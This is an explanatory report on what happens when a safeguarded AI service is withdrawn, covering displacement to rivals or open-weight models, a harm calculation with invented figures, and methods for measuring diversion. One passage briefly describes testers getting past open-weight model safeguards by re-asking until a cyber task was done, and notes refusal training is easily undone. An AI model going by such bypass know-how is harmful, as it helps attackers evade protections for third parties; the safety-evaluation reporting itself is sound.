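# Where users go when a safeguarded AI service is suddenly withdrawn

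## What counts as a withdrawal, and why the destination matters

On 12 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, its newest model for the general public, because a US government order barred foreign nationals from using it and the company had no quick way to check users' nationality. The government lifted the order on 30 June and customers regained access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

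In the meantime, people who had been using a heavily safeguarded model had to do something else, and some may have moved to a less protected model. Anyone who orders a withdrawal, or judges it afterwards, has to consider whether it makes people safer if some of them switch to a service with weaker protections.

A withdrawal is the end or suspension of access to a service for its existing users, regardless of who ordered it. Every complete withdrawal looks the same in the provider's records because use drops to zero. Any harm from using that service also drops to zero, but whether total harm falls depends on where users go next, which the records don't show.

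### Kinds of withdrawal

Withdrawals differ in what users lose and in who decides to withdraw the service. Both affect where users go, mainly by determining what they can still easily access.

| Kind | What users lose | Who usually decides | What stays within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Everything, for minutes or hours | Nobody; something breaks | The same service, soon |
| Country block | The service, inside one country | A regulator, or the provider itself | The same service through a VPN (software that makes a connection appear to come from another country) |
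| App-store removal | The phone app | The store's owner | The website, and sometimes copies already on phones |
| Closure to an age group | The service or its main function, for minors | The provider, often under legal pressure | The adult service, for anyone who passes as older |
| Removal of a feature | One function | The provider | The rest of the service |
| Retirement of a model | One model | The provider | The provider's other models |
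| Shutdown | Everything, for good | The provider or its funders | Nothing from that provider |
| Government order | Whatever the order covers, sometimes more | A government | Depends on the order's terms |

The last row overlaps with the others, since a government can order almost any of them. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reported the first national blocks of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which were both government orders and country blocks. The blocks were temporary. Malaysia restored access after nearly two weeks, and Indonesia did so conditionally after X Corp promised improvements in writing (APSN, 2026). A withdrawal can also affect more people than the order behind it covers, as when the order against Fable 5 named foreign nationals but everyone lost access to the model.

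*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the other kinds of withdrawal. It lists 30 events on 19 platforms, between February 2023 and May 2026, in which a platform changed or ended people's relationships with AI companions, meaning chatbots that users treat as friends, partners or confidants. In eleven of them a service, character or model disappeared, and in eight of those the whole service closed, as the companion app Soulmate did. Seven reduced how much people could use a service, including Character.AI's decision to limit under-18s to two hours a day and then bar them from open-ended chat. Two removed an app from Apple's phones while the website kept working. Only one simply removed a feature, when the companion app Replika dropped erotic role-play in February 2023.

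These counts are a poor guide to how common each kind is. Do and colleagues started from apps with at least a million downloads, added a separate search for shutdowns, and kept partial changes only where users had visibly objected. Their six types don't include outages or national blocks.

They attributed 15 of the 30 events to safety or regulation and 11 to commercial or organisational trouble, but among the eleven disappearances, six had commercial reasons and five had safety or regulatory ones. Embodied, which made the companion robot Moxie, closed because a funding round collapsed. Such a closure displaces people just as a safety closure does, so someone planning a safety withdrawal can learn from it, even though nobody expected it to make anyone safer. Third parties can also cause these events. App-store policies forced changes on SpicyChat and Chai, and the role-play site Janitor AI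 lost its connection to a model supplier because of the supplier's terms of use.

Two similar cases don't count as withdrawals. The first is a change that leaves access intact, such as a stricter content filter or a new model behind the same character. Users may leave because of it, and Do and colleagues count several such events, but the service is still available. The second is a decision not to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Nobody outside the company had come to rely on that model, so there were no users to displace. Arguments about displacement sometimes treat holding a model back as a withdrawal, but they shouldn't. Holding a model back can lose the developer customers, but it does not push existing users from a safer service to a worse one.

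### What users do next

A person who loses a service can do five things.

The least disruptive option is to switch to the same provider's fallback, the service or model it offers in place of the withdrawn one. Anthropic left all its other models running in June, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) made clear on the first day, so a Fable 5 customer could keep working in the same account with an older Claude. Shutdowns rarely leave a fallback, and outages often take the fallback down too.

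The user can also move to a comparable rival, a competitor's service that does about as much to prevent the harm in question, or to a less-safeguarded service, which does less. The same service can be comparable for one harm and less safeguarded for another. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and called its safeguards and security mixed. The model helped develop cyberattack tools and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI used for comparison, but it seemed harder to trick or hijack than other Chinese open models. Whether a user who moves to GLM-5.2 has moved to a less-safeguarded service therefore depends on whether the concern is biology or hijacking, and finding out requires testing.

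Circumvention is continued use of the withdrawn service despite the block, for example through a VPN or a false date of birth. Someone who reaches a blocked chatbot through a VPN generally has the same safeguards as before, so this differs from moving to a less safe service. But a fourteen-year-old who claims to be nineteen may get an adult version without the protections that the provider built for teenagers.

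The remaining possibility is that the person gives up the activity and doesn't move to another service. A decision-maker worried about misuse would hope for this result, but it isn't always harmless. Do and colleagues found more expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thinking in companion users' Reddit forums right after a disruption, though forum posts cannot show which writers had stopped and which had moved on.

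Displacement is the movement of a withdrawn service's use to other services, comparable or worse. The basic measure of displacement is the diversion ratio, which is the share of the withdrawn service's use that goes to one named destination. The ratio counts use rather than users because many people already split their activity among several competing services, which is called multi-homing. Suppose someone sent 100 messages a week to a chatbot that has been withdrawn. If 60 now go to the provider's fallback, 25 go to a rival where the person already had an account, and 15 are never written, the diversion ratio to that rival is 25%. A survey asking "did you switch?" would record only a yes or a no for this person and miss how their use was divided.

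### Safeguards, and models that nobody can switch off

What a user stands to lose by moving is a set of safeguards, and they work in rather different ways.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon. Misuse classifiers are smaller automated systems, separate from the model, that inspect requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Age checks keep minors out of a service or steer them to a restricted version. Crisis referral means that a chatbot responds to signs of suicidal thinking or acute distress by pointing the user to a helpline or another source of help. Monitoring means that the provider searches past use for patterns of abuse and closes the accounts behind them. Refusals, classifiers and monitoring mostly protect third parties, whereas age checks and crisis referral protect the user. A coding assistant and a companion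 app can therefore both count as well safeguarded even if they share few safeguards.

None of these safeguards is reliable alone, and some users try to defeat them with "jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's protections, so developers combine several. For Fable 5, Anthropic used refusals, classifiers and monitoring, and set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. This safety margin was much wider than for any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledged complaints that its safeguards were too broad. A customer who fell back from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 got a less capable model with a looser filter. It is not obvious which of those two differences matters more for safety.

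All of this assumes that the provider runs the model on its own computers and users reach it over the internet. The provider of such a hosted service can monitor and filter use, ban users and, if necessary, withdraw the service. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone may download and run, so its developer cannot switch it off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans need control over access, which ends once the files are public. Refusal training remains in the files, but people who have them can often undo it easily. In AISI's tests of recent open-weight models, the safeguards did little to stop the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few cyber tasks, and the testers asked again until it complied.

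Open weights have advantages, which AISI also sets out. An organisation can run the model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without fear that a supplier will change or retire it. Every sudden withdrawal of a hosted service therefore gives users another reason to choose a model that nobody can withdraw. Open-weight models can still have safeguards, because a company that hosts one for the public can add classifiers and age checks like any other provider. But no one can make every host do so, and nobody oversees a person who runs the model at home.

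By late 2026, open-weight models were a very good alternative. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the scores of the leading open-weight models on a common index and looked up when a closed model had first reached the same level. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

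The lag is longer for cyber capabilities, which caused the trouble over Fable 5. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI had measured four to seven months in the middle of the year, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It used its own tests and different models, so the two sets of figures don't establish that the lag has grown again.

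A lag of a few months hardly matters to someone who wants a conversation partner or help with a letter, since the best closed model of the previous summer did both very well. Half a year may matter a great deal to someone looking for software flaws at the limit of what models can do. After a withdrawal, open-weight models should therefore attract people most for ordinary uses, if they are willing to set one up or find a site that hosts one.

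### Two expectations about where people go

Many people approach a withdrawal already expecting one of two outcomes.

One expectation is that users switch to rival assistants, which do much the same things, cost little or nothing to try, and in many cases are already on the user's phone. Anthropic made a version of this argument on the day of the suspension, when it wrote that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what had alarmed the government. Anthropic had an interest in getting its model back, but it also published test results at the end of the month showing that every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. That is evidence of what was available elsewhere, but it doesn't show how many people switched. Users who are attached to an AI companion may also move to other services. Do and colleagues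 describe earlier research on the closure of Soulmate, in which users tried to recreate their lost companions on other platforms.

If this expectation is right, a withdrawal can make things worse. A provider that monitors its service can notice an attacker or a user in crisis, but nobody can once that person is running a downloaded model at home.

The opposing expectation is that friction makes many users stop. Moving means opening a new account, perhaps paying again, losing saved conversations and settings, and in a workplace getting someone's approval. Much everyday use is casual and may not be worth that effort, and some of it happens only because the service is easy to reach. When SpicyChat's iPhone app stopped working, users complained about the inconvenience even though the same characters were still available on the website. The complaints don't show that anyone stopped, but they suggest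 that people notice even a small obstacle. On this view, a withdrawal can reduce harm even if everyone who moves ends up on a worse service, as long as enough others stop. How many is enough depends on how much worse the new services are.

Both expectations can be true of the same withdrawal, because they tend to describe different people. Attached users and determined attackers have the most reason to look for a substitute, and casual users have the least. If harm were spread evenly over users, it would be enough to count how many moved. But where a small group accounts for most of the harm, a withdrawal could fail even if nine users in ten stopped, if the remaining tenth includes the dangerous users and they have gone to a service with no safeguards. A withdrawal could also succeed even if nearly everyone moved, provided that they moved to a comparable rival and the few dangerous users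 found nothing as capable as what they lost.

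## Calculating whether a withdrawal reduces harm

Whether a withdrawal succeeds or fails comes down to a short calculation. For one kind of harm, and for the average user of the withdrawn service:

**change in harm per user = (D₁ × h₁) + (D₂ × h₂) + … − h₀**

Each D is the diversion ratio to one destination, and each h is the harm rate there, for instance the number of users in every 100,000 who cause or suffer a given harm in a month. The last term, h₀, is the harm rate the withdrawn service would have had if it had stayed open. A positive result means the withdrawal increased harm.

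The ratios must add up to one, so the destinations have to cover everything displaced users do, which means using the provider's fallback, switching to each rival, stopping use and circumventing the withdrawal. Users who regain access under the same safeguards keep the old harm rate, so they add nothing to the change in harm.

The calculation should use the harm rates of the displaced users, who may differ from a destination's existing customers. If an unfiltered chatbot's regular users are mostly adult hobbyists, their harm rates are a poor guide to what happens when teenagers arrive from a closed companion app. Analysts usually assign a rate of zero to users who stop altogether, but that may be too low for a companion app, given the distress that Do and colleagues saw in users' forums after disruptions. An analyst who thinks that losing the service does harm can use a higher rate.

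Because the ratios measure use, a person who sends 60% of their messages to the fallback counts as 0.6 of a user there. This treats harm as proportional to use, which is a simplification because an attacker may need only one useful answer.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A chatbot closes, and its use divides between a comparable rival, a less-safeguarded service and stopping.

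| Destination | Share of use | Harms per 100,000 users a month | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable rival | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |
| Less-safeguarded service | 15% | 10 | 1.5 |
| Stopping | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.7 |

If the withdrawn service had a rate of 2 harms per 100,000 users a month, the withdrawal has raised the rate by 0.7, or about a third. If its rate was 5, the withdrawal has lowered it by 2.3, or nearly half. Users went to the same places in both cases, so an observer could not tell from a count of where they went whether harm had risen or fallen.

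The break-even share is the share of users moving to less-safeguarded services at which total harm stays the same. If 60% still move to the rival, they contribute 1.2 harms, and the other 40% either move to the less-safeguarded service or stop. The break-even share x then solves 1.2 + 10x = h₀, where h₀ is the withdrawn service's harm rate. It is 8% if h₀ is 2 and 38% if h₀ is 5, so the better the safeguards on the withdrawn service, the less displacement it takes to cancel the gain from withdrawing it. The less-safeguarded service's harm rate matters as much. If it were 20 instead of 10, the break-even shares would halve, to 4% and 19%.

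Sometimes the harm rates are enough to show whether a withdrawal reduces harm, without data on the last 40% of users. If all of them went to the less-safeguarded service, the total harm rate would be 5.2, so withdrawing a service with a higher rate than that reduces harm. Withdrawing a service with a rate below 1.2 raises harm even if the whole 40% stops, because the users who went to the rival already produce 1.2.

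These are all monthly rates, so the total effect is the sum over months, and the ratios change from month to month as people return, settle into other services or take the activity up again. Suppose the chatbot had a million users and a rate of 5 harms per 100,000 users a month, and closed for one month. The closure avoids 23 harms. When the chatbot reopens, everyone comes back except a third of those who had gone to the less-safeguarded service. The people who stay there are 5% of all users, and their harm rate is now 10 instead of 5. That adds 2.5 harms a month, which cancels the 23 avoided after a little over nine months. How long people actually stay varies a good deal between services.

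If the closure is permanent, people who stopped may start again somewhere else. In the example, the gain would last until 23 of the 25 percentage points of users who stopped had resumed on the less-safeguarded service.

Sometimes a provider uses the closure to repair the service, so that h₀ is lower when it reopens. That gain counts in favour of the withdrawal only if the provider could not have made the repair while the service was running.

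### When risky users move differently

The calculation so far assumes that the people who went to each destination were a representative sample of all users. In the version where the withdrawn service stood at 5, suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 users either intend misuse or are at high personal risk, and that this 1% accounts for four-fifths of the harm on every service. These numbers are also invented.

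| | 99,000 ordinary users | 1,000 risky users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly harms on the withdrawn service | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Monthly harms if all of them used the comparable rival | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Monthly harms if all of them used the less-safeguarded service | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Share moving to the rival | 60.5% | 10% | 60% |
| Share moving to the less-safeguarded service | 14.3% | 80% | 15% |
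| Share stopping | 25.2% | 10% | 25% |
| Monthly harms after the withdrawal | 0.5 | 6.6 | 7.1 |

The shares for all users match the earlier example. An analyst who had only those shares would again calculate 2.7 and report that harm had nearly halved, when it had risen from 5 to 7.1.

For each destination, the true contribution to harm is the average diversion ratio times the average harm rate, plus the covariance of the two across users. Multiplying the averages alone omits the covariance, which is positive when the people who go to a destination are also those who do or suffer the most harm there.

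If everything else in the table stays the same, the withdrawal leaves total harm unchanged when about 54% of the risky group, or some 540 people in 100,000, goes to the less-safeguarded service. If another 540 ordinary users went there instead of stopping, they would add about 0.01 harms a month. A survey of 1,000 displaced users would reach around ten members of the risky group, even if they were as willing to answer as everyone else, so an ordinary survey gives its least reliable estimate for the share that decides the result.

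The error can also make a withdrawal look worse than it was. If only 5% of the risky users went to the less-safeguarded service, 60% went to the rival and 35% stopped, while the shares for all users stayed the same, the total would be 1.9. If the total was 2 before the closure, the withdrawal would slightly reduce harm, although the averages predict a rise. This might happen with a companion service whose most vulnerable users were young and couldn't pay for an unfiltered alternative.

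### Where diversion ratios come from

*Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) defines a diversion ratio as the fraction of people who switch to a particular substitute, among those who stop buying a product when its price goes up. Economists use these ratios mainly to judge mergers. If many of the customers who leave one shop go to a particular competitor, a company that owned both could raise prices and keep most of the business.

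They also show that a product has no single diversion ratio. Each person ranks the alternatives the same way whatever made them leave, but a price rise mostly drives out people who care about price, a drop in quality drives out people who care about quality, and a removal drives out everybody. The measured ratio is an average over whoever left. For a removal, it equals the substitute's gain in sales divided by the removed product's total previous sales.

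Evidence about people who left a chatbot by choice, because of its price or a stricter filter, may not show where users go when a service is withdrawn. Using data on American car sales, Conlon and Mortimer estimated that about 20% of buyers who gave up a model after a small price rise bought no car at all, compared with about 15% after the model was removed. Price rises most affect people with low incomes, who are more likely to go without. In a simulated data set on breakfast cereal, the different methods agreed to within about 5%, because the simulated shoppers differed less in what they would buy instead.

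An analyst who lacks data can divide displaced users among the remaining services in proportion to market share, but only by assuming that they will choose as people who were not using the withdrawn service do. If the withdrawn service had 20% of the market, a large rival 40% and a small unfiltered service 2%, half the displaced users would go to the large rival and 2.5% to the unfiltered one. Conlon and Mortimer call the assumption behind this method "no selection", meaning that the people who picked a product do not differ from those who didn't. That is hard to believe of a companion app, or of a model that people chose for its skill at finding software flaws.

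Second-choice data show how far off the rule can be. *Estimating Preferences and Substitution Patterns from Second-Choice Data Alone* (Conlon, Mortimer and Sarkis, 2023) used a 2015 survey in which 53,328 American car buyers named other cars they had considered. Diversion between two cargo vans was about 67%, while between similar sedans it was below 10%. Buyers who need a cargo van have few alternatives, so many would switch to the other van even if its share of the whole car market were small.

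Britain's Competition and Markets Authority asks shoppers where they would go if their store closed. It prefers this question to one about prices because too few shoppers say they would leave over a price rise. A provider planning a withdrawal could ask its users almost the same question, though what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they actually do.

Experiments that take products away avoid that problem. Mortimer (2022), in *Diversion and the Use of Second-Choice Data*, describes one that removed each of six popular snacks from 66 vending machines in Chicago office buildings for two and a half to three and a half weeks. Salt, sugar and nut content did not fully predict which snacks would replace the missing ones, for example how close a substitute Peanut M&M's are for Snickers compared with Milky Way. Users may likewise find two chatbots with similar features and test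 scores to be poor substitutes.

The closest parallel to a sudden shutdown in this literature is a hospital that a disaster closes overnight. In *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand*, Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021) studied six such closures, caused by an earthquake, two tornadoes and Superstorm Sandy. They fitted eight standard models to patients' choices before each disaster and compared the predictions with where patients went afterwards. Every model predicted too little movement to the hospitals that took in the most patients. The model that used only market shares was among the worst. Its shortfall grew by about six points for every ten points of observed diversion. For models that also took account of travel time and each hospital's general appeal, the shortfall grew by a little under four.

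Part of the explanation seems to be that patients of the closed hospital disliked travelling more than their neighbours did, so they went somewhere close. Some may also have followed their doctors. When NYU Langone closed after Sandy, the models badly underestimated how many patients would go to the hospital that had taken on many of its physicians. Many AI users also have the choice made for them, because a company that builds an app on a model decides which model replaces it. An analyst who relies on market shares is therefore likely to spread displaced users too evenly across the remaining services and miss the one or two that receive most of them. If one of those has weaker safeguards, the calculation will understate the harm.

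The share of users who stop is the hardest to estimate with a model of demand. In Conlon and Mortimer's car data, leaving out differences in how much buyers care about price raised the estimated share who would buy nothing from around 20% to around 89%. The estimate also depends on how large the analyst assumes the potential market to be. In the worked example, moving ten percentage points from stopping to the less-safeguarded service adds one harm per 100,000 users, which is more than the 0.7 that made the withdrawal harmful. It would be unwise to rely on a model's estimate of the stopping share without checking it against some direct observation.

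### What is known about switching between AI services

No study of AI services has yet produced a full set of diversion ratios for a withdrawal, but there is evidence on how many services people use and on what happens to older models when new ones come out.

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of seven AI chat services in late 2025. The 170 people who gave complete answers had used an average of 2.83 services in the previous six months. Only 17.6% had used just one, and 52.9% had used three or more. People like these can move easily because most already use other services. But the sample is small and came largely from professional networks and Reddit forums on AI and productivity. Four in five respondents used AI every day, and more than a quarter were software developers, so the average for the general public is probably lower.

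The survey also asked how subscribers would react if the price rose by 25%. Of 69 paying ChatGPT users, 14 (20.3%) would move to a competitor and 10 (14.5%) would give up AI tools, so about 58% of those leaving would switch. That figure does not fit the formula because it describes people who would leave over price while ChatGPT was still available. Another 21.7% would have moved to a cheaper plan, which a withdrawal would also remove, and 43.5% would have kept paying. The survey did not ask either of these groups what they would do if ChatGPT disappeared.

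A user with several accounts may still rely almost entirely on one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examined business use of language models through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. More than half of firms used a single model in any given month. Most of those that used several still put over 90% of their use on one, and the researchers interpret the rest as experimentation. If that main model disappeared, such a firm would have to move nearly all its work, though it would already have tried an alternative.

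Sources disagree about how hard it is to switch AI services. Awan and colleagues call switching costs negligible, since a user can simply open another browser tab. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists them among the things that protect the large American companies from cheaper rivals, along with the bundling of AI into other products and customers' trust. Both can be right about different users. A person with a one-off question loses nothing by asking another chatbot, but a firm that has built its software around one model, or a person with two years of saved conversations, loses much more. In the formula, users who can switch easily would have high diversion to rivals immediately, while the others would move more slowly and perhaps be likelier to wait for the service to return.

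*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) provides the earliest evidence on which models replace which, tracking use on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the new model drew its use mainly from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly brought in new use instead of taking it from other models. Fradkin's later study with Demirer, which supersedes this one, covered a longer period and also found that new Sonnet models took use from older Sonnets and little from other companies' models.

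Market shares would not have predicted that. It suggests that many Claude customers who lost one model would switch to another Claude model if one were available, so a provider's fallback could retain many of the displaced users. But a launch shows who moves willingly to a newer model, whereas a withdrawal forces users onto an older model or a competitor's. Users who would happily upgrade within a family might switch to a competitor rather than accept a weaker model.

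Substitution between models is hard to estimate from price changes because there are few price changes to study. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper at New York University, found that the posted prices of individual models barely moved between August 2025 and February 2026. Lisk therefore grouped models into broader products by provider and used a nested logit, a standard demand model. Within each group, this model assumes that departing customers split in proportion to market share, so it partly assumes where users would go after a withdrawal, which is what a planner needs to find out.

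Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured ability, yet they made up less than 30% of use on OpenRouter throughout 2025. Most business customers evidently saw open-weight models as imperfect substitutes for closed ones. Programming customers chose models close to the frontier, while role-play and translation ran mostly on considerably less capable ones. After a withdrawal, role-play users would therefore have many more acceptable alternatives, including open models, than programmers would.

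Those figures are for 2025, and open-weight models have since come much closer to the best closed ones. According to Taboga, use of open-weight and Chinese models rose sharply in the eighteen months after the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, while use of closed models also kept growing. Displaced users can also find that their preferred alternative has no capacity for them, so they have to wait or go elsewhere. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded the company's computing capacity for serving the model, and it temporarily stopped taking new subscribers.

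None of this evidence separates people who intend misuse, or who are in crisis, from other users. OpenRouter's public figures count tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and heavy users aren't necessarily dangerous. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, Grok was the only service whose users rated its content policy as their strongest reason for choosing it, and over-strict filtering was the second most common complaint across all services, after made-up answers. This is weak evidence about misuse, because only 26 Grok users answered the question about why they chose it, and most people who dislike filters have innocent reasons. Still, someone who chose a service for its looser rules would probably look for loose rules again after losing it. If that is also true of the few who mean harm, the covariance in the calculation is positive, and multiplying the averages will make a withdrawal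 look safer than it was.

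## Choosing a way to measure where users went

Anyone judging a withdrawal has to estimate its diversion ratios. The evidence can come from traffic figures, comparisons with places that kept the service, panels that follow the same people, surveys of former users, or experiments that block an app for volunteers. All of these methods are complicated by the fact that some of the people who go to a rival after the cut-off would have gone there anyway.

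### Traffic and market shares

Firms such as Similarweb and Sensor Tower estimate visits and users for the large chatbots, so within days of a cut-off an analyst can compare rivals' traffic before and after it. These totals include people who would never answer a survey, but they can't show whether a rival's new visitors came from the withdrawn service.

Market shares are even harder to interpret than totals. Suppose people make 100 visits a day to chatbots, 20 of them to a service that then closes and 40 to its largest rival. If all 20 visits simply stop, the rival still has 40 visits, but its share rises from 40% to 50%. A service's share can also fall without anyone leaving it. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) put ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites at about 76% in June 2025 and 53% in May 2026. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026) reported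 that ChatGPT's share of users was down to 46.4% by the end of that May, yet it still had 1.1 billion monthly users.

Shares also don't show how much the services' users overlap. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), the percentages of American adults who ever use each of seven chatbots add up to 116%. Only about half of adults use any chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), so the average user has tried more than two. But Apptopia (2026) found that 86% of Americans who use chatbot apps used only one in the second quarter of 2026, counting an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month. Pew's measure shows how many people already know an alternative, while Apptopia's shows how many already divide their use. After a withdrawal, a rival that people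 had tried once and forgotten could gain a lot of use without gaining any new accounts.

Growth in the whole market also looks like displacement. PPC Land (2026) reported Edison Research survey figures in which weekly AI users rose from 52% to 65% of American adults between February and May 2026, an increase of about 35.6 million people. If a chatbot had closed that March, its rivals would have gained millions of users even if none of the chatbot's users had moved to them.

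Other news can have the same effect. In early 2026 Claude overtook ChatGPT in iPhone app downloads in the US and Canada after the US Department of Defense blacklisted it, and Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements raised its daily users by 11%, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. An analyst studying the withdrawal of a third chatbot in those weeks could easily have concluded that its users had moved to Claude.

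Traffic figures are still worth collecting as a check on other methods. If visits to a rival service did not change, it probably didn't receive many displaced users.

### Comparing with places that kept the service

The usual way to remove the effects of growth and news from the estimate is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a similar group that kept the service. An appendix to *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) explains the method with a well-known study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Card and Krueger compared fast-food employment in both states that February and November, and used Pennsylvania's change to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the rise.

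For a chatbot blocked in one country, the steps are as follows, with invented numbers.

1. Choose an outcome, such as the minutes a week that the chatbot's users spend on rival chatbots, and a similar country that kept the service.
2. Measure the outcome before the block. It is 50 minutes in the blocked country and 40 in the other.
3. Measure it again afterwards. It is now 62 and 45.
4. Subtract within each country, which gives rises of 12 and 5.
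5. Subtract the second rise from the first. The estimated effect of the block is 7 minutes a week.

The method assumes that, without the block, use of rivals would have changed by the same amount in both countries, and that nobody changed their behaviour beforehand because they expected the block. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) sets out these assumptions formally. It doesn't matter that the two countries started at different levels. The assumption that nobody acted early is easier to meet when a withdrawal is sudden than when it is announced. If users had a month's notice, the "before" period should end on the day of the announcement.

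The first condition, known as parallel trends, is impossible to check directly, but earlier data can cast doubt on it. According to *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026), the gap between the groups should have been flat before the event. Suppose the gap in the example had already been widening by 3 minutes a month, and the two measurements were a month apart. Then 3 of the 7 minutes would probably have appeared without the block, which would explain only the other 4. Even that correction assumes the gap would have kept widening at the same pace.

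If no single country is similar enough, researchers can combine several into one comparison, a method called synthetic control. They collect a pool of countries that kept the service and choose weights, perhaps 60% for one country, 30% for a second and 10% for a third, so that the weighted average tracks the blocked country's use of rivals in the months before the block. After the block, the weighted average estimates what the country's use of rivals would have been without it, and the difference between actual use and that average is the estimated effect. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, they repeat the exercise for each country in the pool as if it had been blocked. If several of these tests produce gaps as large, the original estimate is weak evidence that the block had an effect.

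*Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025) recommends that test, along with a long period of data from before the event and a published list of how much each country contributes. The answer can still depend on how the researchers set up the method, and *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) warns against deciding which version is right by how closely it matches the data from before the event.

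Both methods give biased results if the withdrawal also affects the comparison group. *A robust regression approach to synthetic control with interference* (2024) examines this bias for synthetic control. The mistake is easy to make with AI services, because the obvious comparison for a withdrawn chatbot is another chatbot, which its users may have switched to. A country that kept the service is usually a safer comparison, but some withdrawals are worldwide. Italy's neighbours kept access to ChatGPT when Italy blocked it in 2023, but Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everybody, so there is no unaffected country to compare with the traffic shares from those nineteen days.

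### Following people, and asking them

A panel records the same people before and after a withdrawal, so it can show whether those who lost a service are the ones who now use another. Country averages can't show this. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used a panel to study the opposite of a withdrawal, the opening of ChatGPT's search function to all users on 5 February 2025. It compared 945 households that had previously used ChatGPT anonymously with 429 that used Gemini and had never used ChatGPT. ChatGPT use rose over the following weeks, and the study detected no overall fall in conventional web searches. A planner could use the same design to study a withdrawal by comparing households that had relied on the lost service with those that had relied on another.

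The main weakness of panels is their size. Like surveys, they include too few risky users to show where that group went, and they struggle to measure small services even among ordinary users. Epoch AI (2026) and the polling firm Ipsos put weekly use of Claude among American adults at 3.0%, 4.4% and 4.3% in three survey waves in March and April 2026, with an uncertainty range of 3.4% to 5.4% for the last figure. A rival's gain of half a percentage point after a withdrawal could easily go unnoticed. Tracking software also records visits to websites and apps, so a panel member who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home may appear to have stopped using AI.

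Surveys let researchers ask people directly about private use, and about their reasons, which no traffic record contains. They are often the only evidence about a small service, as with the survey taken after a wellbeing app left the UK. The quality of a survey depends a good deal on who recruits the respondents. A provider that writes to its own mailing list hears mostly from people who still open its emails. These are probably its more loyal customers, who may be more likely than others to have waited for the service or used its fallback. Epoch AI's survey avoids this problem because Ipsos drew its panel from a sample of home addresses. People who wanted a service for something harmful are unlikely to say what they use now in either kind of survey.

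### Blocking an app for volunteers

An experiment avoids most of these problems by choosing at random who loses the service. The best model for a withdrawal study is *Market Definition in the Attention Economy* (2022), in which Aridor blocked Instagram or YouTube on people's phones and recorded what they used instead.

Aridor recruited Android users in March 2021, mostly through university laboratories in the US and Hong Kong, and paid them $50 each. Their average age was 26, according to Kellogg Insight's *If Your Favorite App Disappeared, How Would You Spend That Time?* (2023). They installed parental-control software that logged the time spent on every app and could block an app and its website. Of these users, 349 also installed a browser extension that logged their computer use.

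The main analysis covered 374 people: 127 lost YouTube, 124 lost Instagram and 123 kept everything. The lottery accounted for each person's previous use of the two apps. About half of the blocked participants lost the app for one week and the rest for two. They knew they might lose a non-essential app, but learned which one by text message only two hours beforehand, so the block came almost as suddenly as a real withdrawal. The software ran for a week before the blocks and for two weeks after them, and only eight people dropped out.

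During the first week, people without Instagram spent 22.7% more time on other social apps than the control group did. They also spent about 10% more on messaging apps, though the evidence for this is weaker. People without YouTube spent 15.1% more time on social apps but no detectable extra time on other entertainment apps, the category Google's app store puts YouTube in. As with the vending-machine snacks, similarity did not predict well where people went. The YouTube group also spent 3.5 minutes a day more than the control group on newly installed apps, whereas the Instagram group showed no clear increase. Aridor interprets this to mean that YouTube users had to look for alternatives, while Instagram users already knew theirs.

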